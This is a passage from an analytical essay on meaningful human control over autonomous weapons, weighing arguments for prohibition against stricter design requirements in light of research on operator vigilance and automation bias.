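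Moyes worries that autonomy will stretch the meaning of "attack". If a general could treat a month of strikes across a province as one attack, a single judgment at the start would cover all of them, including some that would be unlawful on their own. Civilians are better protected when people judge particular events over a short time and a small area. Moyes argues that in equally complex environments, a larger area or a longer mission always means less control, because people and vehicles move and the commander's aims may change.

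Whether a veto is enough then depends on where one attack ends and the next begins. If each dive by one of the six munitions is a separate attack, the 2013 requirement of a positive human act would rule out relying on a veto, however alert the operator, and each munition would have to wait for approval. If the whole four-hour mission is one attack, the launch is the positive act and nobody has to approve anything afterwards. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that the law does not settle the question. An attack can involve several strikes on several objects, and nobody has fixed how close together those must be.

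In its 2025 position, the ICRC counts each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, but says that all of these attacks begin when a person activates the weapon. A commander can therefore judge them all in advance if the limits are tight enough. Under Article 36's approach, the weapon must stop and get a person's approval before each new attack. Evidence about attention is a bigger problem for Article 36 because its standard relies on a person making a real judgment each time, possibly 200 times a week.

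Article 36 does not, however, demand that a person watch every weapon. In 2014 it discussed munitions that search a small area for the heat of an engine and fire at the first match. The commander has no say after launch but has some control through choosing where and for how long the weapon searches. But Article 36 also pointed out that a tractor or a school bus might give off similar heat, and that neither governments nor manufacturers had published what else could match.

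Its other example was Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that could find its own targets. Article 36 cites the Peace Research Institute Oslo as saying that this ability was poorly suited to the war in Afghanistan. The rules of engagement there required a person to monitor the missile until impact, so it was given extra mechanisms for human oversight. The armed forces themselves turned to real-time supervision because limits on area and time were not enough in more complicated surroundings.

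Moyes wrote in 2016 that some capacity for timely intervention "may be necessary" when a weapon operates for longer. Roff and Moyes ask for this capacity more generally, but they allow "another system, process, or human" to intervene, within anything from picoseconds to days. A second computer that blocked attacks near known airfields could therefore qualify. It would avoid the problem of tired supervisors, but it could fail along with the first computer if both used the same outdated map.

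### Article 36 on the UN drafts

The July 2024 draft of the treaty language defined autonomous weapons to include those that need "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) supported this wording because it would stop states from avoiding the rules by adding a token human. Article 36 welcomed requirements for ways to deactivate weapons but warned against treating them as "a solution in themselves". Like the ICRC, it wanted a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It did not comment on the draft's instruction to states to reduce automation bias.

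Article 36 did comment on the next draft, in early 2025. That draft dealt with harmful bias in systems, such as software that misidentifies members of some groups more often than others. In *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, Article 36 called automation bias "a completely different issue" that threatens meaningful control and risks making human decisions nominal. The distinction matters because correcting a data set does not stop an operator from agreeing with whatever the screen shows.

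If automation bias can make a decision nominal, and weapons with nominal human input count as autonomous, then a weapon that waits for approval could count as autonomous because of how its operators behave. This follows from the two sets of comments together, though Article 36 did not spell it out. This reading would deal with the gap in the ICRC's ban, but it would be difficult to apply because whether a weapon fell under the rules might depend on how tired its crew was. Governments would need an agreed way to measure how often operators reject bad targets, and Article 36 has not proposed one.

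The organisation named two big omissions in the draft, and automation bias was not one of its main complaints. The draft did not properly address weapons aimed at people, and it placed no duty on users to understand the weapon and its likely effects where they are using it. The organisation had said in 2024 that training should help build this understanding. A commander who understood that the munitions might mistake a civilian radar for a target could redraw the search area before launch, so the duty would do some good even if the supervisor later fell asleep.

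### Whether the idea ever meant physical control

Roff later complained that people had misunderstood meaningful human control. In *Magnifying human confusion*, a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay written after a 2024 conference in Vienna, she argued that the term had always referred to processes and rules, never to physical control of a weapon. Nobody has physical control of an arrow or a shell after releasing it. In her view, talk of people "in" or "on" the loop therefore confuses the issue. It can also lead to worse attacks, if someone prefers an unguided mortar to a more accurate system merely because a person fires the mortar.

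Roff also recalls Moyes saying in private that "meaningful human control" was a "political concept" meant to get governments negotiating. The 2016 papers openly describe it as a space for discussion and negotiation, and say that the word "meaningful" mainly signals a need for further definition.

The early papers support much of her account. The 2013 requirement of a positive act applies to starting an attack. In discussing heat-seeking munitions in 2014, Article 36 accepted that people can exercise some control by choosing the area and time. Roff and Moyes placed control in design, training and accountability as well as in the attack itself. None of these papers requires a person to steer a weapon or pull a trigger for every shot.

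But Article 36, and later Roff and Moyes, asked for more than processes and rules. In 2013 Article 36 rejected the idea that setting a mission's parameters is enough. In 2016 Roff and Moyes wrote that orders from higher levels of command cannot provide control over an attack, and that an autonomous weapon must not go from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. In her 2024 essay, Roff quotes their remark that it is appropriate to view control "beyond limited engagements". In the 2016 paper, this remark introduces controls before and after the fighting, which Roff and Moyes wanted in addition to human judgment of each attack.

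Roff's contrast between rules and physical control thus leaves out what the early papers emphasized most, a person who makes a decision about each attack. That person need not touch the weapon but must understand the situation and think about it, and a rule can require this but not ensure it. Because meaningful human control includes this judgment about each attack, research on tired or overtrusting operators raises the possibility that an army could follow every procedure and still lack such control. If meaningful human control consisted only of processes, the research would simply help governments write better ones, for instance with shorter shifts.

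## The case for prohibition

Better procedures would be little help if no procedure could make supervisors dependable. An argument for prohibition can be built on that claim, and at its strongest it has four steps:

1. Lawful attacks need human judgment while the attack is under way.
2. A supervisor with a veto cannot reliably supply that judgment.
3. No feasible change to equipment, training or working conditions would fix this.
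4. States should therefore ban weapons that depend on such a supervisor.

The steps come from different people. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, makes a detailed case for the first. It argues that weighing civilian harm against military advantage takes human judgment, which nobody can reduce to an algorithm. In one example, an autonomous aircraft has correctly located an enemy leader in a city, but the balance keeps changing because cars come and go and a school bus might drive into the scene. The ICRC, by contrast, thinks people can make the legal assessment before launch if the limits are tight enough. The first step is therefore most convincing in places like cities, and much less so where civilians could not enter the area.

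Sharkey accepts the second step, at least when the time to veto is short, and Cummings's experiments provide some of the evidence for it, but Cummings prefers control through decisions made in advance. The political theorist Elke Schwarz comes closest to the third step in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* but does not call for a ban there. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, the campaign it helped to found, want bans, but mostly for other reasons.

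### Supervision in name only

In 2012, Human Rights Watch called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", a term it used both for weapons with no human supervisor and for those whose supervisor has so little influence that the weapon is effectively unsupervised. Its examples of the second kind were a person with too little time to override the machine and a single operator overseeing dozens of aircraft. In US tests that August, one operator commanded a swarm of drones with a laptop and a military radio, but many experts doubted that one person could effectively oversee a large swarm.

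Human Rights Watch (2013) kept this definition in a briefing on the US directive, although the directive's own term also covers well-supervised weapons. Even some supporters of these weapons accepted part of the point. One of them, the US Army lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher, wrote that oversight would not be effective if the operator rubber-stamped attacks.

The six loitering munitions are a borderline case. Their operator has twenty seconds rather than half a second, and is watching six weapons rather than dozens. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that drawing the line would take further study. As with the UN draft's "nominal human input", the difficulty is that whether a weapon was banned might depend on how tired its operator was.

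Human Rights Watch now uses a different test for which weapons to ban. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) calls for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that "inherently operate without meaningful human control" and those that target people. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons but regulate them, with rules that could cover the operator's ability to intervene and where and how long the weapon operates.

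The word "inherently" makes the 2025 definition a worse fit for the vigilance argument than the 2012 one. A weapon that fires within a tenth of a second of finding a target inherently lacks control, because no operator could veto the shot in time. But a munition does not inherently lack control just because its operator gets tired, since a rested operator might control it well enough.

Human Rights Watch still wants an explicit ban on weapons without meaningful control. Its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, delivered in January 2026, criticized the UN draft for requiring human judgment and control without making clear that weapons lacking them should be prohibited. By September the organization was prepared to leave the ban on targeting people to later treaty negotiations so that governments would adopt the existing text.

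Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also calls for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The campaign worried that the UN talks had become so focused on legal compliance that governments might neglect the broader importance of human control over force. It counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. It also described a way around the consensus rule, and this option matters more now that the November conference has declined to order negotiations. Under the CCW, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and a negotiating conference follows if a majority of the treaty's members, at least 65, agree. By August, 66 members had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, though some of them might not vote to bypass the others.

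Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) is the closest the organization has recently come to an argument from human limits, but it is about software that helps people choose targets and expressly leaves out autonomous weapons. It calls for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states meet several conditions. One is that systems stay "within the cognitive capacities of users". Another is that life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice, which would cover operators who approve every target without looking. But a moratorium with conditions assumes that states could eventually meet them, which is hard to reconcile with the third step of the argument.

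### Schwarz on moral agency

Schwarz argues that the operator of an AI-enabled weapon is one component of the system. The operator sees the battlefield through sensors, software and a screen, and these influence which actions seem reasonable. Schwarz objects to the common view that a weapon is a tool whose operator stands outside it and stays in charge.

Schwarz uses an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. To take responsibility for an act, people must see themselves as moral agents, know enough to foresee what might happen, and make a decision that is really their own. Schwarz argues that AI-enabled weapons undermine these conditions in three ways:

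- **Cognitive limits:** People working with computers tend to rely on quick, automatic reasoning, which skips over doubt and missing evidence. They also treat an opaque machine as if it had intentions and expertise, and come to see themselves as the novice.
- **Limits on knowledge:** The operator often cannot tell what the software is responding to. Schwarz's example is a neural network that appeared to distinguish wolves from dogs but was really detecting snow in the background.
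- **Limits on time:** The ship-defence gun Phalanx can finish an engagement within seconds, and faster software leaves even less time to deliberate.

Schwarz accepts that training and long experience might overcome operators' cognitive limits, but points out that AI systems depend on frequent software updates. An operator's understanding of how a system behaves may therefore soon be out of date. An operator who had watched a weapon make thirty correct dives would have little basis for predicting the next one if engineers had changed the target-recognition software overnight.

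This problem is different from the vigilance decrement because an operator could be wide awake and still judge each target in the terms the console provides. Schwarz also worries that, over years, people who seldom make hard moral decisions unaided will become worse at making them. Shorter shifts would not help with this loss of skill.

Schwarz's evidence is weaker than the third step requires, though. In the wolf example, researchers trained the network badly on purpose to see whether people would notice. Most participants spotted the problem when the researchers showed them which parts of each picture the network had used. An army could also stop updating a weapon's software during a deployment and retrain its operators after each change. Breaks and feedback helped people stay attentive in laboratory vigilance tasks. The third step is most convincing when time is very short, because training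 won't let a person assess a target in half a second.

Schwarz is "doubtful" that people can keep enough control for a morally meaningful decision, but stops short of calling for prohibition. Schwarz still thinks meaningful human control is useful as a legal concept because it can preserve a minimum of human involvement.

### Guns that defend ships and bases

The argument that a weapon should be banned if its operator has too little time to override it seems to rule out weapons that few people want to ban. The US Navy first installed Phalanx on a ship in 1980, to shoot down incoming missiles. A land version called C-RAM protected American bases in Iraq from 2005 and reportedly intercepted more than 100 rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Human Rights Watch quotes the military analyst P. W. Singer, who wrote that C-RAM's operator has half a second to override it and that few are willing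 to challenge its decisions. If such a nearly useless veto is enough reason for a ban, states would have to give up C-RAM and the protection it provides against rockets.

Human Rights Watch's first reply, in 2012, was partly to call these defences "automatic". It followed Sharkey's distinction between automatic machines, which carry out a set sequence in structured surroundings, and autonomous ones, which operate in open surroundings. The label does not settle much, because a gun that selects and attacks targets by itself is still an autonomous weapon.

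Its more substantial reply was that these weapons seem less dangerous to civilians because they are stationary and defensive, and their targets are munitions. A mortar round carries no people, so shooting one down requires little human judgment, and the first step of the argument hardly applies. In 2025 Human Rights Watch listed Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome among existing weapons with limited targets, areas, periods of operation and surroundings. Its proposed treaty would cover every autonomous weapon but ban only the most problematic, which suggests that such defences would be regulated rather than banned. Stop Killer Robots did not mention an exemption for them in its August 2026 briefing, but a ban on anti-personnel weapons would presumably not apply to a gun that shoots at rockets.

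An exemption would have to depend on what the weapon shoots at as well as what it is called. Newer versions of Phalanx can also defend against helicopters and small boats, which may carry civilians. The exemption would also have to depend on where the weapon is used, since even a successful intercept can drop shrapnel on people below.

The worst accident usually mentioned in this context occurred in July 1988, when the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Human Rights Watch describes Phalanx as having been involved, but the ship fired surface-to-air missiles on its captain's authority after the crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. Because people approved the attack, it is poor evidence about vetoes, but it is a good reason not to extend an exemption for shooting down missiles to all flying targets.

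There is also a principled reason to treat defence against incoming munitions differently. In its 2026 briefing on military AI, Human Rights Watch argued that a force cannot choose a method that leaves too little time for precautions and then use the lack of time as an excuse. A ship's crew does not choose how fast an enemy missile arrives, but the army with the loitering munitions chose a weapon with a twenty-second dive when it could have chosen one that circles for a minute first.

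However, the exemption weakens the argument for prohibition, because accepting it means accepting that narrow limits on targets and surroundings can make a weapon tolerable even when the human veto is almost useless. An army that wants to send anti-radar munitions over an empty desert can fairly ask for the same exemption.

### Airliners, reactors and cars

If the argument for banning autonomous weapons rests only on the fact that people monitor machines badly, it would also justify banning airliners and nuclear reactors, which hardly anyone thinks states should do. Pilots who monitor autopilots and operators who monitor largely automatic nuclear plants are subject to the same lapses as weapons crews.

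The best reply is that these industries have other safeguards besides the monitor. Reactors shut down automatically when certain measurements leave the safe range, and regulators in several countries expect a plant to cope with roughly the first half-hour of an accident without operator action. Airliners normally have two pilots, as well as separate systems that warn of terrain and other aircraft. In the munitions example, once the munitions are in the air, only the monitor can prevent a mistaken match from leading to a strike on the airfield.

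The risks also fall on different people. Airline passengers choose to fly and benefit from it, whereas the evacuees on the bus did not agree to have munitions circling overhead. People also do not normally try to fool an autopilot, but an enemy has strong reason to place a decoy transmitter near a school or jam the radio link.

These differences justify stricter rules for weapons than for aircraft, but they do not show that a ban is the only option. The reactor example suggests adding safeguards that work when the operator does nothing, such as a hard-coded exclusion zone around the airfield.

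Schwarz discusses a 2016 car crash in Florida that supports the same conclusion. A Tesla driver was relying on the car's automated driving features when a white lorry trailer crossed the road against a bright sky. Neither the software nor the distracted driver braked, and the driver died. Schwarz argues that the software processed a statistical pattern where a person would have seen a lorry. US investigators blamed, among other things, the driver's overreliance on the automation and a design that allowed long periods of inattention. They recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but did not recommend a ban.

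Supporters of prohibition can reasonably argue that civil safety rules depend on learning from accidents. Investigators can usually reach a crashed car and recover its data, but after a strike the wreckage may be in enemy territory and the army may keep the logs secret. Outsiders would then struggle to tell whether a change meant to improve supervision had worked. This is a reason to distrust an army's assurance that its design works, though it does not prove that every design would fail.

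### Which weapons the argument reaches

If a weapon would be acceptable to use with nobody watching, its safety doesn't depend on the veto, and evidence that supervisors fail is no reason to ban it. A gun that fires only at incoming rockets over open water would probably meet this test. The six munitions would not meet it over the district with the airfield, because the veto is the only thing left to stop the mistaken attack.

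The same munitions might pass over sea where the only radars belong to enemy warships. The vigilance argument therefore supports prohibiting certain uses more directly than it supports prohibiting a type of hardware, and it does not support a ban on all autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots are not asking for a total ban either, at least under the broad definition of "autonomous weapon" used here.

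There are practical reasons to draw a ban more widely than the argument from vigilance limits requires. A munition bought for use at sea can later be used over a town, and outsiders would find it hard to check how an army supervised it. In 2012 Human Rights Watch warned that states become more reluctant to give up a weapon the further its development has gone. It also cited Armin Krishnan, author of a book on military robots, who argued that armies would come to see such weapons as a necessity once they were in wide use. Supporters of a wide ban need reasons like these as well as the research on attention, because they explain why governments should not trust armies to keep to the acceptable uses.

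### Objections that do not depend on mistakes

Now suppose the operator never tires and stops every unlawful attack. The vigilance argument would disappear, but some objections to autonomous weapons would remain.

Human Rights Watch argues, much as the ICRC does in objecting to "death by algorithm", that a machine that selects people by weight, heat or sound cannot understand the value of a life and violates their dignity by reducing them to data points. This objection is about weapons that target people, so it does not obviously apply to munitions that target radars, although strikes on radars can also kill their crews.

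In *Programmed to Obey*, the legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) raise a different objection, assuming for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow IHL as well as people do, or better. IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to, so soldiers can spare someone they are legally allowed to kill. Shany and Shereshevsky think this freedom is part of what keeps war human.

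Shany and Shereshevsky use a story George Orwell told about fighting in the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not feel like shooting a man in that state. A weapon built to attack every lawful target would have fired. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that it matters that a human could have chosen not to fire, for a good reason or for none, and that the person under attack can hope for this. They do not rest their case on compassion, partly because human emotions also lead to cruelty.

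A reasonable objection is that the commander who launches an autonomous weapon also makes a choice, and can choose restraint by telling it to attack only radars or to leave retreating vehicles alone. Real weapons attack what their target settings allow, which may be far less than the law permits. But a commander cannot foresee the man with the trousers, so autonomous weapons would still remove some of the freedom that Shany and Shereshevsky value.

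They acknowledge that other considerations could override their argument, especially if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering. They also say the argument would be weaker if engineers built weapons that imitated human restraint, though they see few signs that states plan to build such weapons. They claim only that their argument makes autonomous weapons harder to justify, not that it makes them impossible to justify.

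They take meaningful human control to mean that an operator can intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement, and they expressly include a human on the loop. An attentive supervisor with a veto could satisfy them, provided the supervisor was free to spare lawful targets as well as to stop unlawful attacks. An operator who caught every mistake but had orders never to interfere with a lawful strike would not satisfy them. Their objection would therefore apply even if supervisors caught every error, but it does not require a ban on every supervised weapon.

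Orwell spared the soldier simply by not firing, but a supervisor with a veto can spare someone only by noticing them, deciding to intervene and pressing a key in time. The research on attention matters here because a tired supervisor who has stopped opening the camera picture will not see the man holding up his trousers. If governments tried to answer Shany and Shereshevsky by adding a supervisor to every weapon, they would also have to show that the supervisor was paying enough attention to have a real choice. Requiring approval before each attack would make restraint the default again, but only if operators really looked before approving.

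Vigilance research adds much less to Human Rights Watch's dignity objection, which would apply however well the supervisor performed. Its main use there is political, because a government that rejects claims about dignity may still care how many civilians its weapons kill. Evidence that supervisors' vetoes fail gives such a government a reason to support some of the same prohibitions.

The vigilance argument and Shany and Shereshevsky's argument would both be weaker if the weapons became very accurate. A supervisor would have fewer mistakes to miss, and a large enough reduction in suffering could override the value of human choice. Someone who wants a ban to remain justified despite such improvements would have to argue that a machine should not select people to kill even when it selects correctly.

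## The case for stricter design requirements

The case for stricter design requirements is that some changes to equipment, training or working conditions would make supervisors dependable, or close enough to it, and that governments should make armies adopt them. Supporters of a ban can argue that no feasible change would make supervisors dependable. The strength of the case for requirements depends on the particular changes and the evidence for each.

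### Sharkey's five levels of control

In April 2018 Sharkey gave governments at the UN talks a scale of human control that he adapted from research on people who supervise machinery. The scale makes up the second half of his guidelines for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

| Level | What the human does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
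| 2 | Chooses which targets to attack from a list that a program provides | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Approves a target that a program has selected, before the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a restricted time to veto an attack on a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Nothing, because a program selects the target and starts the attack | Unacceptable |

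In Sharkey's ideal case, the person understands the target area at the time of the attack, notices anything that has changed since planning, thinks actively about the target and has enough time to do so. The person must also have a quick way to suspend or abort the attack, even if they chose the target themselves.

The verdicts are based on a distinction between two kinds of reasoning. Deliberate reasoning is slow and needs attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning is quick, but people using it suppress doubt and ignore missing evidence. Someone reasoning this way may see people loading rakes onto a truck and conclude that they are loading rifles, or may mistake a man firing a rifle for a fighter when a glance around would show that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats.

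Sharkey opposes having a person approve a target selected by a machine because people who get a single answer from a computer tend to trust it and stop looking for contrary information. He cites Cummings's Tomahawk test as evidence. He thinks a short veto period makes this bias worse by leaving no time for doubt. He also objects to vetoes because international humanitarian law tells attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt, whereas under a veto a doubtful attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes.

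This legal objection doesn't apply when a weapon needs an operator's approval to attack, since an operator in doubt can do nothing. Sharkey gives the same verdict on requiring approval and on allowing a short time to veto. This obscures the difference that matters most when an operator has stopped paying attention, which is that an attack goes ahead without a response only under the veto.

The difference between choosing from a list and approving a single target is also small. A manufacturer could turn approval into choice by displaying two radars instead of one. Sharkey partly anticipates this, warning that people may just accept the top entry on a ranked list. He would allow a list only if somebody has shown that operators deliberate over it, but he does not say how to show this.

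### A strict default with agreed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini, two other members of the committee, are more permissive. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* argues that no single level of control suits every weapon. By default, they would require a person to choose each target, either unaided or from alternatives that a program suggests. States could relax this requirement only through internationally agreed exceptions written as "if-then" rules.

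The "if" part of a rule covers the weapon's purpose and targets, where it operates, whether civilians are there, and how it works. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making are all reasons for stricter control because they make a weapon less predictable. The "then" part specifies what the human must do.

Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that an operator's approval could be enough when commanders have already chosen and mapped the targets, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. They would also consider approval where no civilians are present. They think a veto might be enough for weapons that defend occupied sites or vehicles. They would never accept a weapon that selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

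Amoroso and Tamburrini would also require armies to teach operators about the weapon's limits and about automation bias. Weapons would have to be designed to give operators information they can understand and an explanation of why the weapon is about to attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider weapons that cannot provide these incompatible with meaningful human control. In 2019 they thought most deep neural networks, the software behind much modern image recognition, would fail this test.

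If the strict default were already law and exceptions required consensus, one objecting state could block an exception for a weapon. But the CCW would also need consensus to adopt the default, so a single state can currently prevent its adoption there.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would make an exception for a ship's missile defence, such as Phalanx. The gun protects a crewed ship and shoots at incoming missiles, so a supervisor with a veto would be enough. In a footnote, they acknowledge that some attacks come too fast for any human to react. For those, they suggest special rules and a display whose colours show how closely each incoming object resembles a known projectile. Such a display might help the crew decide when to switch off automatic fire, but it could hardly help them judge each shot. The target and the surroundings, rather than the supervisor's veto, justify the exception. A good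 rule would therefore be strict about both, for instance by not letting the gun fire automatically at helicopters or small boats.

A loitering munition over a town would get no exception, because it is attacking rather than defending, nobody has picked its targets in advance, and civilians are all around. It could search for radars and report them, but the operator would have to choose which to attack. If the operator had stopped paying attention, the munition would attack nothing. An operator with automation bias, however, might still choose a civilian airfield's radar because the console mislabels it "air-defence radar".

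Under this rule the munition would no longer operate as an autonomous weapon over the town. Amoroso and Tamburrini's regulation would have the same effect there as a ban on autonomous attacks, although the army could keep the hardware.

### What an interface can do

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), draws on published research and interviews with eight experts. Puscas concluded that it is unreasonable to expect a supervisor to stay vigilant continuously.

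One remedy is to give the supervisor something useful to do. Puscas cites a British Ministry of Defence proposal that interfaces prompt operators to search for particular objects or explore anomalies. The console could also send messages reminding the operator to check the system's status. Mica Endsley, one of the experts, thought the tasks had to be meaningful. The operator of the six munitions could, for example, mark schools, bus routes and airfields as each munition approached them. This would keep the operator looking at the ground and might reveal the civilian radar before a dive began.

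Puscas is cautious about how much training can achieve. Selection helps because some people are better at staying vigilant, and it also helps to teach operators where a system is likely to fail. But even well-chosen, well-trained people make more errors the longer they supervise a system. Training is still necessary, because a crew that doesn't understand an automated weapon cannot really control it.

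Explanations can also persuade people to trust a machine when they should be checking it, and they take time to read. It may also be unclear how to act on them. Suppose the console reports an 87% probability that a radar is a legitimate target. Puscas asks whether 87% is enough to attack, what the other 13% means, and whether the screen should say "87% certain" or "13% uncertain". But Puscas also reports that in some studies people performed better when told how uncertain a system was, including when they had to take over from it.

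A simple screen is also not always safer. Under the US directive, interfaces should be readily understandable to trained operators, but many of the engineers Puscas draws on think that simplifying a display merely hides a system's complexity. Puscas also says that the Patriot operators in 2003 had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, with displays that were confusing and sometimes wrong. In Scharre's account of the Tornado shootdown, by contrast, the operator authorised the shot. On either account, more time would have helped only if the operators could have found out that the display was wrong.

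### Whether remedies reduce automation bias

Some evidence suggests that military training reduces automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found people from the United States Military Academy less prone to it than the general public. The paper attributes part of the potential for improvement to training in decision-making and AI. But people who join a military academy differ from the public in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from training.

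Experts may also do better because they care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The four studies that found no such evidence all used experts doing tasks from their own field. Weapons crews might therefore be less biased than laboratory volunteers, at least when rested.

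Even doctors with AI training seem to do badly when an AI gives them wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which some doctors received wrong recommendations and others error-free ones. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those exposed to errors scored about 14 percentage points lower. Their top-choice diagnoses were 18.3 percentage points less accurate.

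The trial suggests that training alone is not enough to prevent automation bias. It doesn't support AI-Rx's conclusion that automation bias "isn't an education problem", because it had no untrained group to compare with the trained doctors. Part of the gap may also reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance on a machine's answer only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem without help. A console that reports only a 94% signal match gives the operator nothing to check. A camera picture with the supposed radar circled might work better, since the operator could see at once that the object stood beside a passenger terminal.

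Designers can also use cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance of a machine's advice, for example by asking people for their own judgment first. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions this reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which people relied less on an AI when they had to consider why it might be wrong. But people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

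Forcing methods do not always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. An army could not assume a method that worked in a writing task or a clinic would work at a weapons console.

Rejecting an attack should be at least as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with an AI's help were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work. If an operator can approve an attack with one key but has to fill in a form to reject it, the form will probably make the bias worse.

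Changing the machine's appearance seems to help less. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation. They reversed their judgments when a robot adviser randomly disagreed with them. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference, and participants trusted the most human-like version only modestly more than the least human-like one.

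### "Mindful" control

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, argues that "meaningful" human control is too vague and too passive a standard. An army could install a stop key, name a responsible commander and still have nobody thinking about the attack. Holland Michel instead proposes "mindful" control, which requires a user who is present, conscious and undistracted, and who notices when tiredness, stress or prejudice might be affecting a decision.

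Taken literally, a rule that operators must stay mindful requires attention that, according to the research, people cannot sustain. Holland Michel writes that a mindful mind "does not wander", but a rule cannot stop an operator's mind from wandering during an uneventful shift.

The standard could also lead to unfair blame. Holland Michel suggests that, after an incident, investigators ask whether the user was attentive and whether they trusted the AI uncritically. The operator who missed the amber mark would fail this test, even if the real mistake was a schedule that left one person alone for four hours. Investigators would first need to ask whether anyone could have stayed attentive in that job.

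The proposal is more useful as a standard for designers. If a munition that finds a match has to circle until somebody has examined the match, the operator needs to be undistracted for a minute at a time instead of four hours. Holland Michel gives a similar example, an interface that requires the user to check other sources for civilians near a target before approving an attack. One reader objected that armed forces would bypass mindfulness whenever it took away an advantage. A software lock would be harder to bypass, though a determined army could still remove it.

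Holland Michel calls the standard measurable but doesn't say how to measure it. Puscas describes simulations that estimated air traffic controllers' workload from their eye movements. An eye tracker could show whether the weapons operator had looked at the passenger terminal, but not whether they had thought about it. Showing operators some bad targets and counting how many they reject would be more informative.

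### Requirements a reviewer could check

The existing proposals contain few numbers. The AutoPractices toolkit, for which researchers consulted 49 people, recommends testing interfaces with users, limiting the speed of decisions, and using precise metrics and independent audits. It doesn't specify what score a weapon should achieve. The table turns principles like these into tests and marks which parts are inferences from the evidence.

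| Requirement | How a reviewer could check it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to intervene | Time operators from the alert to the stop, including when two alerts coincide | The ICRC asks for "enough time"; the test is an inference |
| No attack without approval | Leave the console unattended, then cut the radio link, and confirm that the weapons attack nothing | Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a stricter default; the test is an inference |
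| Cap on weapons per supervisor | Add weapons until operators miss too many errors or act too late | Inference |
| Inserted test errors | Inspect records of planted errors from ordinary shifts | Inference |
| Measured rate of successful vetoes | Count how many planted errors operators stop in time, and how many correct attacks they stop by mistake | Inference |

A reviewer could base the minimum warning time on how long it takes for 95% of trained operators to finish the task. An average would be a poor basis, because many operators will be slower than average. If 95% finished within 30 seconds, and the munition could not pull away in the last three seconds of its dive, the operator would need at least 33 seconds' warning. The five-second minimum proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation would be far too short in that case. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* makes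 the broader point that armies may need to design and use autonomous weapons at human speed.

Requiring an operator's approval for attacks by default changes the operator's job from watching for rare mistakes to answering a series of questions. This removes much of the vigilance problem but not automation bias. It also means that a lost radio link prevents the attack instead of preventing the operator from vetoing it. Sharkey would still object to operators approving single targets, so an army would have to show that its operators do reject bad ones.

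**Number of weapons.** If thirty 20-second dives occurred at random over three and a half hours, about one in eleven would overlap with another, and doubling the number of munitions would roughly double that share. But real dives will not be random. Several munitions may dive together if an enemy switches on several radars at once. A reviewer should therefore set the cap on munitions by testing such bursts, because testing an average hour would understate the difficulty of the job.

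Software on a munitions console could occasionally display a fake dive at a civilian target and record whether the operator pressed the key to stop it. Airport security already does something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. These planted errors would measure operators' performance and might also improve it, because people catch more errors when errors are common.

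The earlier formula for an operator's best threshold gives a rough estimate of how much planted errors would help. In that example, one dive in a hundred was mistaken, and the operator caught about 49% of the mistakes. If planted errors raised the apparent rate to one in ten, the same operator would catch about 78%, but false alarms would rise from about 0.1% of correct dives to 1.3%. This assumes that the operator cannot tell planted errors from real ones.

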